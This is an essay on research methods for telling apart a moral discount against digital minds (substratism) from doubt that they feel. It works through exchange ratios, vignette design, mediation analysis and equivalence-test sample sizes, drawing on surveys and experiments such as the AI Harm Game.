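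The person with p = 0.001 has no substrate penalty. She thinks it very unlikely that Elena feels anything, but would treat Elena as Maria's equal if Elena did feel. The person with p = 0.5 is far more open to the idea of digital minds, but would value each one at a five-hundredth of a woman even if it did feel.

In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck applies the same reasoning to animals. She multiplies the probability that a species is sentient by the value of helping it if it is sentient. People who think human suffering counts for more than an equal amount of animal suffering can add a weight for each species, although she doubts that anyone can justify a particular weight.

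A researcher who asks for both N and p can calculate the weight as w = 1 / (N × p). Since p and w multiply, logarithms turn their contributions into a sum:

log N = log(1/p) + log(1/w)

For a person with N = 1,000 and p = 0.5, this gives 3 = 0.3 + 2.7 in base-10 logarithms. On that scale, doubt accounts for a tenth of her preference and the weight for the rest. Along with the effect of substrate, the weight includes any other differences she assumes, such as a backup, and any suspicion that digital pain is real but mild.

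The calculation also needs a precise measure of p. On a slider marked in whole percentages, a participant whose credence is 0.001 has to choose 0 or 1 per cent. If she chooses 1, the formula gives w = 1 / (1,000 × 0.01) = 0.1, so she appears to discount digital humans by 90 per cent even though she applies no substrate penalty. If she chooses 0, the formula divides by zero. Letting participants answer in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, avoids both problems.

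### Doubt that every copy shares

Increasing N may not persuade a doubter, because her doubt applies to all the digital humans at once. They run on the same kind of hardware, so if one of them feels, the rest presumably do too. Adding more of them therefore increases the possible benefit but not the chance of any benefit. At p = 0.001, a person who helps 1,000 digital humans has a 99.9 per cent chance of helping nobody. If their chances of feeling were independent, the chance that at least one of them felt something would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

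Some people dislike that kind of gamble. Clatterbuck imagines a choice between helping 100 million shrimp and helping 1,000 people. She gives a probability of 0.1 that shrimp are sentient, in which case helping them adds 1,000,000 units of value. Helping the people is certain to add 40,000. Helping the shrimp therefore has the higher expected value, 100,000 compared with 40,000. To represent someone who is averse to achieving nothing, she squares the probability, which reduces the figure for the shrimp to 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 and makes helping the people the better choice.

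Clatterbuck also considers aversion to the worst outcome, which has the opposite effect. A person who dreads having left a vast number of sentient beings in pain gives that possibility more weight than its probability warrants. For someone with p = 0.001 and w = 1, her illustrative formulas give very different exchange ratios when applied to digital humans.

| Attitude to risk | Formula when w = 1 | Exchange ratio at p = 0.001 |
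|---|---|---|
| Considers only expected value | 1 / p | 1,000 |
| Gives extra weight to the worst outcome | 1 / (1 − (1 − p)²) | About 500 |
| Gives extra weight to making a difference | 1 / p² | 1,000,000 |
| Refuses any rescue with less than a 1 per cent chance of helping | None | No number is enough |

All four people would treat Elena as Maria's equal if they knew she was in pain. A person can therefore refuse to trade at any number without having a substrate penalty.

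Researchers can detect aversion to a wasted rescue by offering participants a similar gamble in which everyone is human. For example, they could describe a medicine that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working and will cure every patient who takes it if it does. Participants who would rather cure one person for certain than give the medicine to any number of patients dislike gambles that will probably fail, regardless of who would benefit. Their refusal to help the digital humans is then little evidence that substrate matters to them.

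### Asking for the number

Health researchers ask similar questions to find out how bad people think an illness is. In *Trading people versus trading time*, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) analysed interviews with 64 people who answered two kinds of question. In a time trade-off, some participants compared living 50 years with paraplegia to living a shorter life in perfect health. Someone who considered 40 healthy years equally good valued a year with paraplegia at 40 / 50 = 0.8 of a healthy one. Saving the lives of 100 people without paraplegia should then be as good as saving 100 / 0.8 = 125 people with it. In a person trade-off, participants gave this second number directly. Earlier studies had found that people's direct answers often differed from those predicted by their time trade-offs.

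The interviews suggest why. When both treatments saved lives, only 5 per cent of participants considered principles other than maximising the benefit when answering the time question, but 68 per cent did when answering the question about people, talking about the equality of lives and not discriminating. Such principles came up less often when at least one treatment cured a condition instead of saving a life. In a substrate study that asks about deaths, someone who values digital humans less but thinks it wrong to rank lives may therefore still answer one for one. A question about headaches should get fewer such answers.

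Two other people objected to the questions, and the team excluded them. One called the person trade-off "disgusting" and likened it to asking which child you love more. In a substrate study, a participant who refuses to answer may be a strict egalitarian or may find it insulting to compare a woman with software. These are opposite views, so the researcher should ask for the reason and report both groups.

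Damschroder and colleagues let people name any number, because answers to a fixed series of numbers depend on whether the series rises or falls. Participants who couldn't name one considered alternating high and low numbers, starting from a high of 6 billion, roughly the world's population at the time. Such a high limit is useful because, if the largest number on offer is 1,000, the researcher can't distinguish someone who would switch at 1,001 from someone who never would.

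The average answer can also be misleading. If 999 participants give a ratio of 1 and one gives 1,000,000, the average is about 1,001, although almost everyone is impartial. The median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is 1. In their fire scenario, Mazor and colleagues adjusted the size of one group from participant to participant. That method estimates a ratio for the whole sample but not for any individual, so researchers can't compare a person's ratio with her beliefs.

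### A scale for substratism

Some people may care much less about digital humans than others do. To measure these differences, Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in *Substratism* and tested whether it predicted people's choices. They define an AI's substrate as including both the hardware it thinks with and the material of its body. They preregistered all five of their studies, which had 2,129 participants in total.

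In the first study, the researchers found that answers to a large set of statements reflected a single underlying attitude, and they reduced the set to eight. The next two studies confirmed this structure with new participants and showed that scores correlated with measures such as how threatening people found AI and how they interacted with it. In the last two, scores predicted whether people put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and in donations to charity. They also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition.

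The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder reports in her newsletter *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents* (2026) that participants favoured one biological human over about 1,000 exact digital copies of humans, and one pig over 1,000 digital pigs. On the simplest version of the formula, a person who chooses the biological being at 1,000 to 1 has a p × w below 0.001. This preference could come mostly from doubt (a low p), mostly from a low weight (a low w), or from a reluctance to gamble.

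The scale predicts choices, but that doesn't settle the question, because doubt that machines feel anything could lead someone both to score high and to give nothing to an AI charity.

Scores had little or no correlation with other prejudices, which Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues take as a sign that substratism has some psychological causes of its own. Doubt about machine minds may be one of them. Racists and sexists rarely deny that the people they look down on are conscious, so a scale that partly measured such doubt would correlate only weakly with scales for racism and sexism. A researcher could check whether the scale measures something besides doubt by testing whether it still predicts rescue choices among participants who report the same p.

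### Donations and paid choices

Using real money makes it costly for participants to express concern they don't have. For example, in Caviola and colleagues' comparison of disabled humans with chimpanzees, participants' answers determined how the researchers divided $100. But donors judge the charity as well as the beings it helps. They may doubt that a charity for AIs can achieve anything. They may also think it has nobody to help yet, which is certainly true of a charity for digital humans, because none exist.

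A divided donation also doesn't give an exchange ratio. A participant who gives $9 to a charity for human patients and $1 to one for digital minds may not value the patients nine times as much. If she wanted her $10 to do the most good, she would normally give all of it to whichever charity she thought did more per dollar, even if the other was 99 per cent as good. People who split their money may be trying to be fair to both causes or to avoid looking heartless. Choosing to read about a charity is even harder to interpret, because it requires almost no sacrifice and even an opponent of AI rights might be curious.

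Experiments can also reverse the incentive by paying participants to do harm. *Moral Concern for AI* introduces the AI Harm Game, in which 498 Americans interacted with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. In each of three rounds, they could harm the AI for a small bonus or refrain. The AI vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and expressed gratitude if they refrained. Participants were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer, yet on average they harmed it in only 1.4 of the 3 rounds. Women and older people were more reluctant to harm it, while people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing.

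Many people, then, gave up money to spare an AI that they probably thought felt nothing. They may have been morally concerned because they saw a small chance that it suffers. They may also have wanted to avoid reading a vivid account of suffering, just as someone might leave the room during a torture scene in a film without worrying about the actor. Participants also became less willing to harm the AI as the game went on. Guilt would explain that, but so would curiosity, since one round is enough to see what happens.

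*Feeling with a robot* describes a less deliberate measure. Researchers told participants stories that personified a robotic toy, asked them to hit it with a mallet, and timed their hesitation. Hesitation is harder to fake than a rating, but people may also hesitate because breaking a toy seems wasteful.

The AI Harm Game had no biological victim, and adding a comparable one would be difficult. A researcher could give a human partner a mild electric shock, but a chatbot can't receive one. The alternative is to show all participants the same written complaints and tell half the participants that a person is typing. This requires deception, and participants will still find the complaints easier to believe when they think a person wrote them.

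## Separating a substrate penalty from doubt about the mind

Participants may favour Maria over Elena, the digital human, only because they doubt that Elena feels anything, whichever judgment or sacrifice a researcher measures. To account for this doubt, the researcher can ask participants to rate how much each being can suffer, estimate how much their concern rises with each point of that rating, and see how much of the gap in concern remains after adjusting for the ratings. A survey about chimpanzees and digital humans provides enough data to try this.

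### How much measured doubt explains

Caviola and Allen (2024), in *Can AI persuade us that it deserves moral concern?*, surveyed 400 US adults. They told participants that digital humans would have exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as biological humans, and described chimpanzees as equal to humans in these capacities. Participants then used sliders from 0 (not at all) to 100 (the same as for a typical human) to rate each being's intelligence, its capacity for suffering and how bad it would be to harm it.

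| Average initial rating | Chimpanzees | Digital humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for suffering | 87.3 | 53.7 | 33.6 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 76.6 | −19.4 |
| Badness of harm | 83.9 | 44.4 | 39.5 |

Participants' doubt about the capacity to suffer averaged 46 points for digital humans and 13 for chimpanzees. They considered digital humans more intelligent than chimpanzees, yet thought harming a chimpanzee was nearly twice as bad.

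Caviola and Allen think that people care so little about digital humans mainly because they doubt that digital minds could feel, and not because of a pure bias against them, though they say this needs more research. Their regression, which estimates how the ratings rise and fall together, allows a rough test. Each extra point for suffering went with 0.65 extra points for the badness of harm, and each extra point for intelligence went with 0.12. Applied to the differences in the table, these slopes give:

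suffering: 0.65 × 33.6 = 21.8

intelligence: 0.12 × (−19.4) = −2.3

explained by both: 21.8 − 2.3 = 19.5

left over: 39.5 − 19.5 = 20.0

Measured beliefs therefore account for about half of the gap. On these figures, doubt is a large cause but not clearly the main one.

Comparing digital humans with biological humans gives a result slightly closer to Caviola and Allen's view. A typical human scores 100 on every slider by definition, so the gap in the badness of harm is 100 − 44.4 = 55.6 points. Doubt about suffering explains 0.65 × 46.3 = 30.1 of these points, and doubt about intelligence explains 0.12 × 23.4 = 2.8. Together they explain 32.9 points, or 59 per cent of the gap, and leave 22.7 unexplained. However, nobody rated a biological human, and careless answers could only move the digital human's scores below 100.

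The 20 points remaining in the chimpanzee comparison can't be attributed to substrate alone, because the two beings also differ in species. If participants gave digital humans 10 extra points for being copies of humans, the penalty for being digital would be closer to 30. If they gave chimpanzees extra points for being innocent or endangered, the penalty would be smaller than 20.

The averages in the table also come from different people. Every participant rated both beings, but the published chimpanzee figures cover only the half randomly assigned to a later task about chimpanzees, and the digital human figures cover only the other half. Random assignment should make the halves similar, but not identical. The slopes also include ratings that participants gave after that task. Since the data are public, a researcher could avoid both problems by calculating each person's initial gap and relating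 it to that person's beliefs.

### Noise in the belief ratings

A participant who thinks digital humans have a fair capacity to suffer might move the slider to 60 one day and 75 the next. This noise makes belief seem less important than it is. Some people who answer 90 have overshot their real belief, so the group's average concern is lower than that of people whose real belief is 90. Some who answer 10 have undershot, so that group's average concern is higher than that of people whose real belief is 10. These differences flatten the line relating concern to reported belief.

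Let T be a person's true belief, e the random error and R = T + e the belief she reports. If each point of true belief adds b points of concern, a regression on reported belief finds, on average, the slope:

b × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely values are spread. The fraction is the question's reliability, the share of variation in its answers that reflects real differences in belief. With a reliability of 0.8, a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.8. The formula is for a regression with one predictor, but it gives a rough idea of how noise in the suffering ratings could have affected the result. The table below shows the corrected slope for suffering and the uncorrected slope for intelligence.

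| Assumed reliability of the suffering rating | Corrected slope | Explained | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.65 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 25.0 | 14.5 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 31.3 | 8.2 |
| 0.52 | 1.25 | 39.7 | About 0 |

Doubt could explain the whole gap if only about half of the variation in the suffering ratings reflected real belief. Concern would then have to rise by 1.25 points for each point of belief in a being's capacity to suffer. That slope can't hold across the whole scale, because concern would have to rise by 125 points on a 100-point slider as belief went from 0 to 100. It could hold over part of the scale, for instance if people have no concern for a being until they think it has at least a fifth of a human's capacity to suffer. If the slope is the same everywhere, it can't exceed 1, and doubt leaves at least about 8 points of the gap unexplained.

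Other errors make belief look more important than it is. Some people put every slider near the top, and some lower their harm rating to be consistent with the low suffering rating they have just given. Both habits would make the slope too steep. If the true slope were 0.5, the beliefs would explain only 14.5 points and leave 25 unexplained.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by asking about suffering in several ways, or by asking again a week later to estimate reliability. They should also look at the participants who gave digital humans 100 for suffering. If these people also gave 100 for the badness of harm, that would be much stronger evidence than any slope that doubt about the mind explains the lower ratings, though people who fully believe in digital suffering may be unusual in other ways.

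### Why mediation analysis cannot settle the matter

The calculation above is a simple form of mediation analysis. This method divides an effect into an indirect part, which works through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct part, which does not. Here the mediator is believed suffering. Being digital lowers it, and lower believed suffering reduces concern. Multiplying the sizes of these two steps gives the indirect part.

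Researchers can randomly assign which being participants read about, but not what participants believe about it. People who believe Elena is in pain may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their concern. In an invented example, half of the participants love new technology and rate Elena's pain at 80 and their concern at 70. The other half dislike technology and rate her pain at 30 and their concern at 20. Dividing the difference in concern by the difference in belief gives a slope of (70 − 20) / (80 − 30) = 1, so each point of belief seems to add a point of concern. But liking technology could raise both ratings while belief adds nothing. In that case, convincing the second group that Elena is in pain would leave their concern at 20.

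Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, argue that measuring a mediator in this way puts an observational study inside an experiment and gives up the main advantage of random assignment. The result is valid only if researchers have accounted for everything that influences both the mediator and the outcome, which they can't be sure of. The same objection applies to De Freitas and colleagues' finding that ratings of biology and mind explained most of why people expected worse service from humanlike robots. Concern may also influence belief, as well as the reverse.

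Changing participants' views during a study doesn't automatically separate a substrate penalty from doubt about the mind either. In Caviola and Allen's study, a chatbot that argued for the equal value of digital humans raised participants' ratings of suffering by 10 points and of harm by 12.5, but it could have increased their concern through arguments unrelated to suffering.

### Information equivalence

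The word "digital" changes what readers believe about much more than hardware. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in research on war and politics. Two versions of a vignette are information equivalent if readers of both have the same beliefs about everything in the background. In symbols, if B is what a participant believes about the background, then for every participant:

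B(after the biological version) = B(after the digital version)

If this fails, background beliefs may explain a difference in concern. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found any sign of awareness of the issue in only 14 per cent.

They demonstrated it with 3,080 Americans who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The country was described as either a democracy or not, and participants said whether they would support attacking it. The team then asked about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth and main religion ten years earlier. In the basic version, readers' beliefs about all ten differed depending on whether the country was described as a democracy. Those who read about a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. These guesses are sensible,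 since readers know what democracies are usually like.

The researchers tried three remedies. Telling participants that the situation was general and not about any particular country made no difference. Specifying the country's alliances, trade and military strength, a method they call covariate control, reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones but left the others large. A story in which chance determined the form of government worked best. Someone shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and the president either survived and the democracy continued, or died and the army took over. Because a bullet's path doesn't depend on a country's wealth or religion, readers had less reason to infer these from its government. Participants were less supportive of attacking a democracy in all three versions, so unequal background beliefs don't always change the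 conclusion.

In another experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, participants read about a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya. An earlier researcher had added an assessment of each applicant's quality as a worker, hoping that any remaining preference for white applicants would reflect racial hostility and not assumptions about work. The assessment did make many assumptions about the applicants more equal, but participants still held different beliefs about how poor the applicants had been as children and how likely they were to have another child. The remaining preference was therefore not conclusive evidence of hostility. Similarly, if participants still favor a biological being over an artificial one after a vignette says both have the same feelings, this is not conclusive evidence of a substrate penalty, because participants may still hold different beliefs about the two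 beings.

Telling participants that Maria and Elena feel the same pain is a form of covariate control. It may equalise participants' beliefs about pain but not about backups or ownership. Researchers can check for remaining differences with placebo tests, which are questions about features that should be the same in both versions. They could ask how many friends Maria and Elena each have, who can switch each of them off, and whether anyone could restore them after an accident.

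Adding more details won't necessarily help. Dafoe and colleagues describe a "plausibility constraint", meaning that the more features a story specifies, the more likely it is to describe something nobody can believe in. Their example is a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. Elena may already be hard to believe in, and giving her no owner, no backup, a mother, a childhood and a mortgage makes her less believable.

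A story in which chance decides who gets which substrate could remove some of these differences more naturally. Suppose two sisters have the same brain disease, and a hospital can replace their dying neurons with either living cells or electronic parts. It has one treatment of each kind and tosses a coin to assign them. Readers have no reason to think that the sister with the electronic brain has fewer friends, belongs to a company or was built for a purpose.

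The coin toss can't remove doubt about Elena's feelings, though. It prevents readers from guessing what kind of person gets an electronic brain, but they may still think that such a brain makes a person unable to feel, and would then doubt the feelings of whichever sister received it. Researchers therefore have to change belief about feelings separately. Three designs attempt this, and their expected results depend on whether people discount Elena because they doubt her feelings or because of her substrate.

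| Design | If the gap is entirely due to doubt | If the gap is entirely a pure substrate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vary whether the text says that the beings feel pain | The gap disappears when participants believe that both feel the same pain | A gap remains when participants believe that both feel the same pain |
| Ask whom to help if Elena does feel pain | Participants call the two headaches equal | Participants still help Maria |
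| Give Maria and Elena the same chance of being conscious | Participants call helping either one equally good | Participants still help Maria |

These predictions assume that participants imagine no other difference between the beings, such as a backup.

### Varying what the text says about feelings

Acharya and colleagues recommend giving some participants information about the mediator and withholding it from others. In their example, an experiment about nominees to the US Supreme Court, all participants saw each nominee's race and background, but only some saw the nominee's party. Among the 583 Democrats, those not shown the party favored black nominees over white ones partly because of assumptions about party.

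In a substrate study, one group would read about Maria or Elena with nothing said about feelings. Another would read that whichever woman they are considering can feel severe pain and is in pain now. The results might look like this invented example:

| Average moral concern | Maria | Elena | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing said about feelings | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Text says that she is in severe pain | 90 | 50 | 40 |

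The information reduced the gap from 60 points to 40, and Acharya and colleagues call this 20-point reduction the eliminated effect. If everyone had believed the information, the remaining 40 points would be the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of being digital when belief about pain is the same for both beings. It would include the substrate penalty and the effect of any other assumed differences.

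But not everyone will believe that Elena is in pain. Acharya and colleagues show that when people only partly accept the information, the eliminated effect is generally too small, so the remaining gap overstates the penalty. Measuring belief in both groups allows a rough correction. Suppose that belief in Maria's capacity is 100 in both rows, while the text raises belief in Elena's from 20 to 60. Those 40 points of belief added 20 points of concern, or 0.5 for each point. Full belief would add another 0.5 × 40 = 20 points, raising concern for Elena to 70 and leaving a gap of 20.

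Unlike the slopes from Caviola and Allen's survey, this one comes from a change that the researcher assigned at random. It is still valid only if the text affects concern solely by changing belief. A sentence about Elena's pain might also suggest that the study is about kindness, or make readers think more about suffering. The slope also comes only from people whose beliefs the text changed. People who are certain that computers can't feel won't change their belief, so the experiment can't measure how much they would care if they did.

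The researcher should also include versions in which neither being feels anything. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) notes that people may care about AIs to which they attribute little or no sentience, and mentions the concern some viewers express at videos of people hitting Boston Dynamics robots. If participants favour an unfeeling human over an unfeeling digital human, the reason can't be that they give less weight to digital pain. They may think that a human body deserves respect or that a human life has value without experience. If they favour the human only when both beings feel pain, a better explanation is that they give less weight to digital pain.

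It is easier to write a convincing version in which Elena has no feelings than one in which Maria has none. People may attribute some suffering to a human even when the text rules it out, as the experiment on patients in a persistent vegetative state suggested. Readers might more easily accept that Maria is briefly under anaesthetic than that she can never feel anything. But they may then care about her because she will wake up, so Elena needs to wake up too.

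### What the Corion experiments can show

In the four main experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, a total of 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an imaginary artificial assistant that does calculations and looks up information. The first experiment varied whether Corion was described as autonomous, meaning able to govern itself, and the second varied whether it was described as sentient. The third and fourth varied both, so Corion was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

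In the second experiment, 133 people read that Corion had no sensations, moods or emotions. Another 123 read that it had all of these and had recently felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room. The first group rated how far Corion had capacities such as feeling pain at an average of 6.45 out of 100, and the second group at 69.37. Plain statements about feelings can have a large effect on what people report believing. Describing a being as outwardly and functionally similar to humans seems to have much less effect. In the experiments in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which had 3,455 participants in total, people attributed very little consciousness to imagined future AIs even when they were indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functionality.

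In the second Corion experiment, the effect on moral consideration was much smaller than the effect on perceived sentience, which was 63 points out of 100. On seven-point scales, participants who read about the sentient Corion scored about 0.4 points higher on whether fairness applies to AIs (p = .036) and about 0.3 points higher on how well people should treat them (p = .054). Those differences are only 6 or 7 per cent of the scales.

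The questions were about robots and AIs in general, so this result does not show that belief in feelings hardly affects moral concern. Someone who accepts Corion enjoys a breeze has no reason to think her own chatbot does. To measure how belief affects concern, the researchers would have needed to ask how bad it would be to hurt Corion.

The larger experiments found clearer effects on moral consideration. In the fourth, with 1,451 participants, stated sentience and stated autonomy each increased it. Moral consideration was lowest when Corion had neither capacity, and was not reliably higher when it had both than when it had one. Describing an AI as having feelings may therefore have less effect if the AI is already described as autonomous, so a single slope may not fit all artificial beings.

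The first two experiments also failed to achieve information equivalence. Participants rated Corion's sentience about 30 points higher when they read that it was independent and able to choose its own goals than when they read that it lacked autonomy. Describing it as sentient increased its perceived autonomy by about 37 points. In the third experiment, participants read about both capacities, and autonomy had only a small effect on perceived sentience (a partial eta squared of .02). Stating explicitly whether a being has a capacity can therefore keep readers from inferring much about that capacity from other details.

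Corion is artificial in every version, so comparing the versions cannot reveal a substrate penalty. Suppose that concern for Corion equals a starting level, plus an amount for the feelings people believe it has, minus a fixed penalty for being artificial. Subtracting the unfeeling Corion's rating from the feeling Corion's removes the penalty, whatever its size. If people instead value artificial feelings half as much as biological ones, the difference between the ratings will be half as large as it would be for a biological being, but researchers could detect this only by also collecting ratings of a biological being.

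A researcher could add a biological comparison by rewriting the texts about Corion to describe a newly discovered animal that helps with simple tasks. Suppose saying that the being has feelings made people equally more likely to believe it does in both cases, but increased their concern twice as much for the animal. That would be evidence that people discount artificial feelings. The animal and Corion would have to be similar in intelligence and usefulness, because a difference in either could explain the result.

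### Asking what people would do if the feelings were real

A conditional question asks participants to set their doubt aside:

> If Elena does feel her headache, and it hurts exactly as much as Maria's, whose headache would you stop? Or would it make no difference?

Participants can answer the conditional question without believing that Elena is in pain. Someone who thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that digital humans feel anything can still say whom she would help if they did. Also asking each participant an ordinary question, without the condition, would help to identify why she favours Maria. A person who stops Maria's headache in the ordinary case but calls the two equal in the conditional case was probably responding to doubt that Elena feels pain. A person who chooses Maria both times may be applying a substrate penalty.

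The committed essentialist may also have failed to imagine the condition. She thinks Elena could never be in pain, and her answer may just repeat what she believes about real computers. An acceptance check would reveal this, because if she rated Elena's pain at 0, she hadn't accepted the condition.

*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* lists as an open question why people are more willing to accept AI sentience in the abstract than in concrete scenarios. Similarly, a participant might sincerely agree that equal pain matters equally but still help Maria when picturing a woman on a bed beside a computer. The conditional question should therefore include the same details as the ordinary one.

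Another way to make the condition concrete is to ask for instructions in advance. The participant reads that scientists have finished a reliable test of whether Elena feels pain, but the result is still in a sealed envelope. She has to leave a nurse one instruction for a positive result and one for a negative result. If she writes "toss a coin" for a positive result and "treat Maria" for a negative one, she has separated her doubt about Elena's pain from her moral view. If she writes "treat Maria" for both, she is giving Elena less weight even when the test finds pain, unless she distrusts the test.

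### Matching the doubt

Instead of removing doubt about Elena, a researcher can add the same doubt about Maria. A proposed vignette might read:

> Maria is a patient with a brain injury. Elena is a digital human whose program is damaged. Neither can move or communicate. Specialists say that each has a 50 per cent chance of being conscious. If either is conscious, she has a severe headache that will last one hour, and the two headaches would hurt equally. If she is not conscious, she feels nothing. Neither will ever recover, and neither has a copy or a backup. You can give an effective painkiller to only one of them.

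A participant who cares only about the chance and severity of pain should find the two choices equally good. If participants accept the stated chances and most still help Maria, doubt about the other being's mind can't be the reason.

The exchange ratio also becomes easier to interpret. When Maria is certainly conscious, the ratio is N = 1 / (p × w), where p is the believed chance that digital humans feel and w is the weight a participant gives them if they do. Now let p(M) be the chance that Maria is conscious and p(E) the chance that the digital humans are. A participant is indifferent between helping Maria and helping N digital humans when:

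p(M) × 1 = N × p(E) × w, so N = p(M) / (p(E) × w)

If the two chances are equal, they cancel and N = 1 / w. The participant who trades at 1,000 to 1 only because she puts p at 0.001 should now accept one for one, while someone who does so because she gives digital humans a thousandth of the weight should still demand 1,000. Making the chances equal would therefore be a good way to test the preference Hossenfelder reported for one biological human over about 1,000 digital copies.

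Aversion to wasting a rescue also matters less when the doubt is matched, because either choice then has a 50 per cent chance of helping nobody, however many digital humans there are.

Researchers could also keep one being on each side and vary the chance that each is conscious. If a participant is indifferent between helping Maria at a 10 per cent chance of consciousness and helping Elena at 40 per cent, then 0.1 = 0.4 × w, so w is 0.25. Participants then don't have to imagine thousands of patients, although many people find small probabilities difficult.

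Participants may not accept the stated chances. If the stated chance is 50 per cent for both but a participant privately thinks it is 60 per cent for Maria and 20 per cent for Elena, that participant will demand three digital humans for one Maria even with w = 1. The researcher therefore has to ask participants what chance they gave each of them. People can easily read more into a chance event, as an experiment by Dafoe and colleagues shows. They described a company that gave out childcare places by lottery, and winners and losers still formed somewhat different beliefs about the company. This is perhaps because the text didn't give the odds, so winners could assume there were many places and losers that there were few. A matched-doubt vignette should state both chances and attribute them to the same specialists.

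Sceptics who reject a 50 per cent chance that Elena is conscious may accept a 1 per cent chance, and the text can state the same chance for Maria. But at 1 per cent, some participants will decide that neither patient needs a painkiller and choose at random, which would look like impartiality. Using several levels, such as 1, 10 and 50 per cent, would show whether the preference for Maria depends on the stated chance.

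Even when the stated probabilities match, the reasons for doubt may differ. Doctors are unsure about Maria because of an injury, but everyone knows that a human brain can support consciousness. Doubt about Elena may concern whether any digital human could ever feel. People may trust a 50 per cent chance based on medical evidence more than one based on a disagreement among philosophers, and may prefer to act on the medical estimate. Maria also had a conscious life before her injury, and participants may want to respect what she would have wished.

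The vignette could give Elena a conscious past as well, but only readers who accept that digital humans can feel would believe it. Alternatively, it could make the doubt about Maria more like the doubt about Elena. Maria might have a rare condition, with scientists evenly split on whether a brain in that state can feel pain. Adding a third patient, a human whose 50 per cent chance comes from an ordinary medical scan, would show whether the reason for doubt matters. If participants favour this patient over Maria, they care about the source of the uncertainty even when both beings are biological, and the researcher should compare Elena with Maria, not with the scanned patient.

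## Sample size, question order and demand effects

If participants' moral concern averages 85 for Maria and 82 for Elena, and the difference is not significant (p = .30), the result shows only that chance could easily produce such a difference. It does not show that no substrate penalty remains, even if the researcher has carefully equalised beliefs, because small studies often give non-significant results when a real gap exists. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found "no effect" in 108 articles from a single psychology journal, and nearly all of them had drawn that conclusion from a non-significant result.

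### Showing that a gap is negligible

No experiment can show that a gap is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a bound that the researcher set in advance. If the bound is 5 points, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of −5 and one against a gap of 5:

t(lower) = (gap + 5) / SE

t(upper) = (gap − 5) / SE

The standard error (SE) measures how much the estimated gap would vary by chance from one sample to another. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, it equals SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread. If both tests are significant at the 5 per cent level, the researcher can reject gaps of 5 points or more in either direction. This happens exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval, a range of gaps compatible with the data, lies entirely between −5 and 5.

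In these invented results, the standard deviation is 25 points.

| People in each group | Estimated gap | 90 per cent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | −1.8 to 7.8 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.2 to 4.8 | A real gap, but smaller than 5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | −1.3 to 2.3 | Any gap is smaller than 5 points |
| 150 | 12 | 7.2 to 16.8 | A real gap of more than 5 points |

A 3-point gap is inconclusive with 150 people in each group, because the true gap could be zero or nearly 8 points, but it is informative with 1,000 in each.

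The conclusion depends on the bound, so *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Lakens's online textbook, advises researchers to state the bound whenever they report a result. It also recommends basing the bound on theory where possible. In one of its examples, researchers thought that women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle as a signal to men. The faces did redden, but too little for men to see, so the result didn't support the theory. Researchers studying substrate could look for a similar threshold in participants' choices. If participants who rate Maria and Elena less than 5 points apart nearly always say that helping one is as good as helping the other, 5 points is a reasonable bound.

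Poor measurement can also make a gap look negligible. If a fifth of participants click at random, a true gap of 6 points shrinks to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which is just inside the bound. Opposite preferences can also cancel out. If half the participants favour Maria by 20 points and half favour Elena by 20, the average gap is zero even though every participant has a preference.

### How many participants a study needs

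Researchers often express a gap as a standardised difference, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 25, a 5-point gap is a standardised difference of 0.2. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80 per cent is a common target. For two equal groups and the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group to detect a difference d is approximately:

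n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To show that the difference is smaller than a bound Δ when the true difference is zero, the formula becomes:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / Δ² = 17.1 / Δ²

The first number falls because each test is one-sided. The second rises because an estimate can be too high or too low, so each direction is allowed only half of the 20 per cent chance of failure.

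| Aim, with 80 per cent power | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.5 | About 63 |
| Detect a difference of 0.2 | About 392 |
| Show that the difference is within 0.2 | About 428 |

The last figure is too low if a small penalty exists. A true difference of 0.1 is half as far from the bound as a true difference of zero, so the researcher needs about 1,240 people in each group.

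Some of the designs for separating doubt from a penalty need even more participants because they compare two gaps. Varying both the being and what the text says about feelings creates four groups. Detecting a 0.2 change in the gap then takes about 785 people per group, or 3,140 in total, which is four times the total needed to detect a single gap of that size.

Rearranging the detection formula gives √(15.7 / n) as the smallest difference that a published study could reliably detect. For Huebner's groups of about 24 people, that is about 0.8, so he had little chance of detecting a moderate difference between the human with a CPU and the robot with a human brain, even if one existed.

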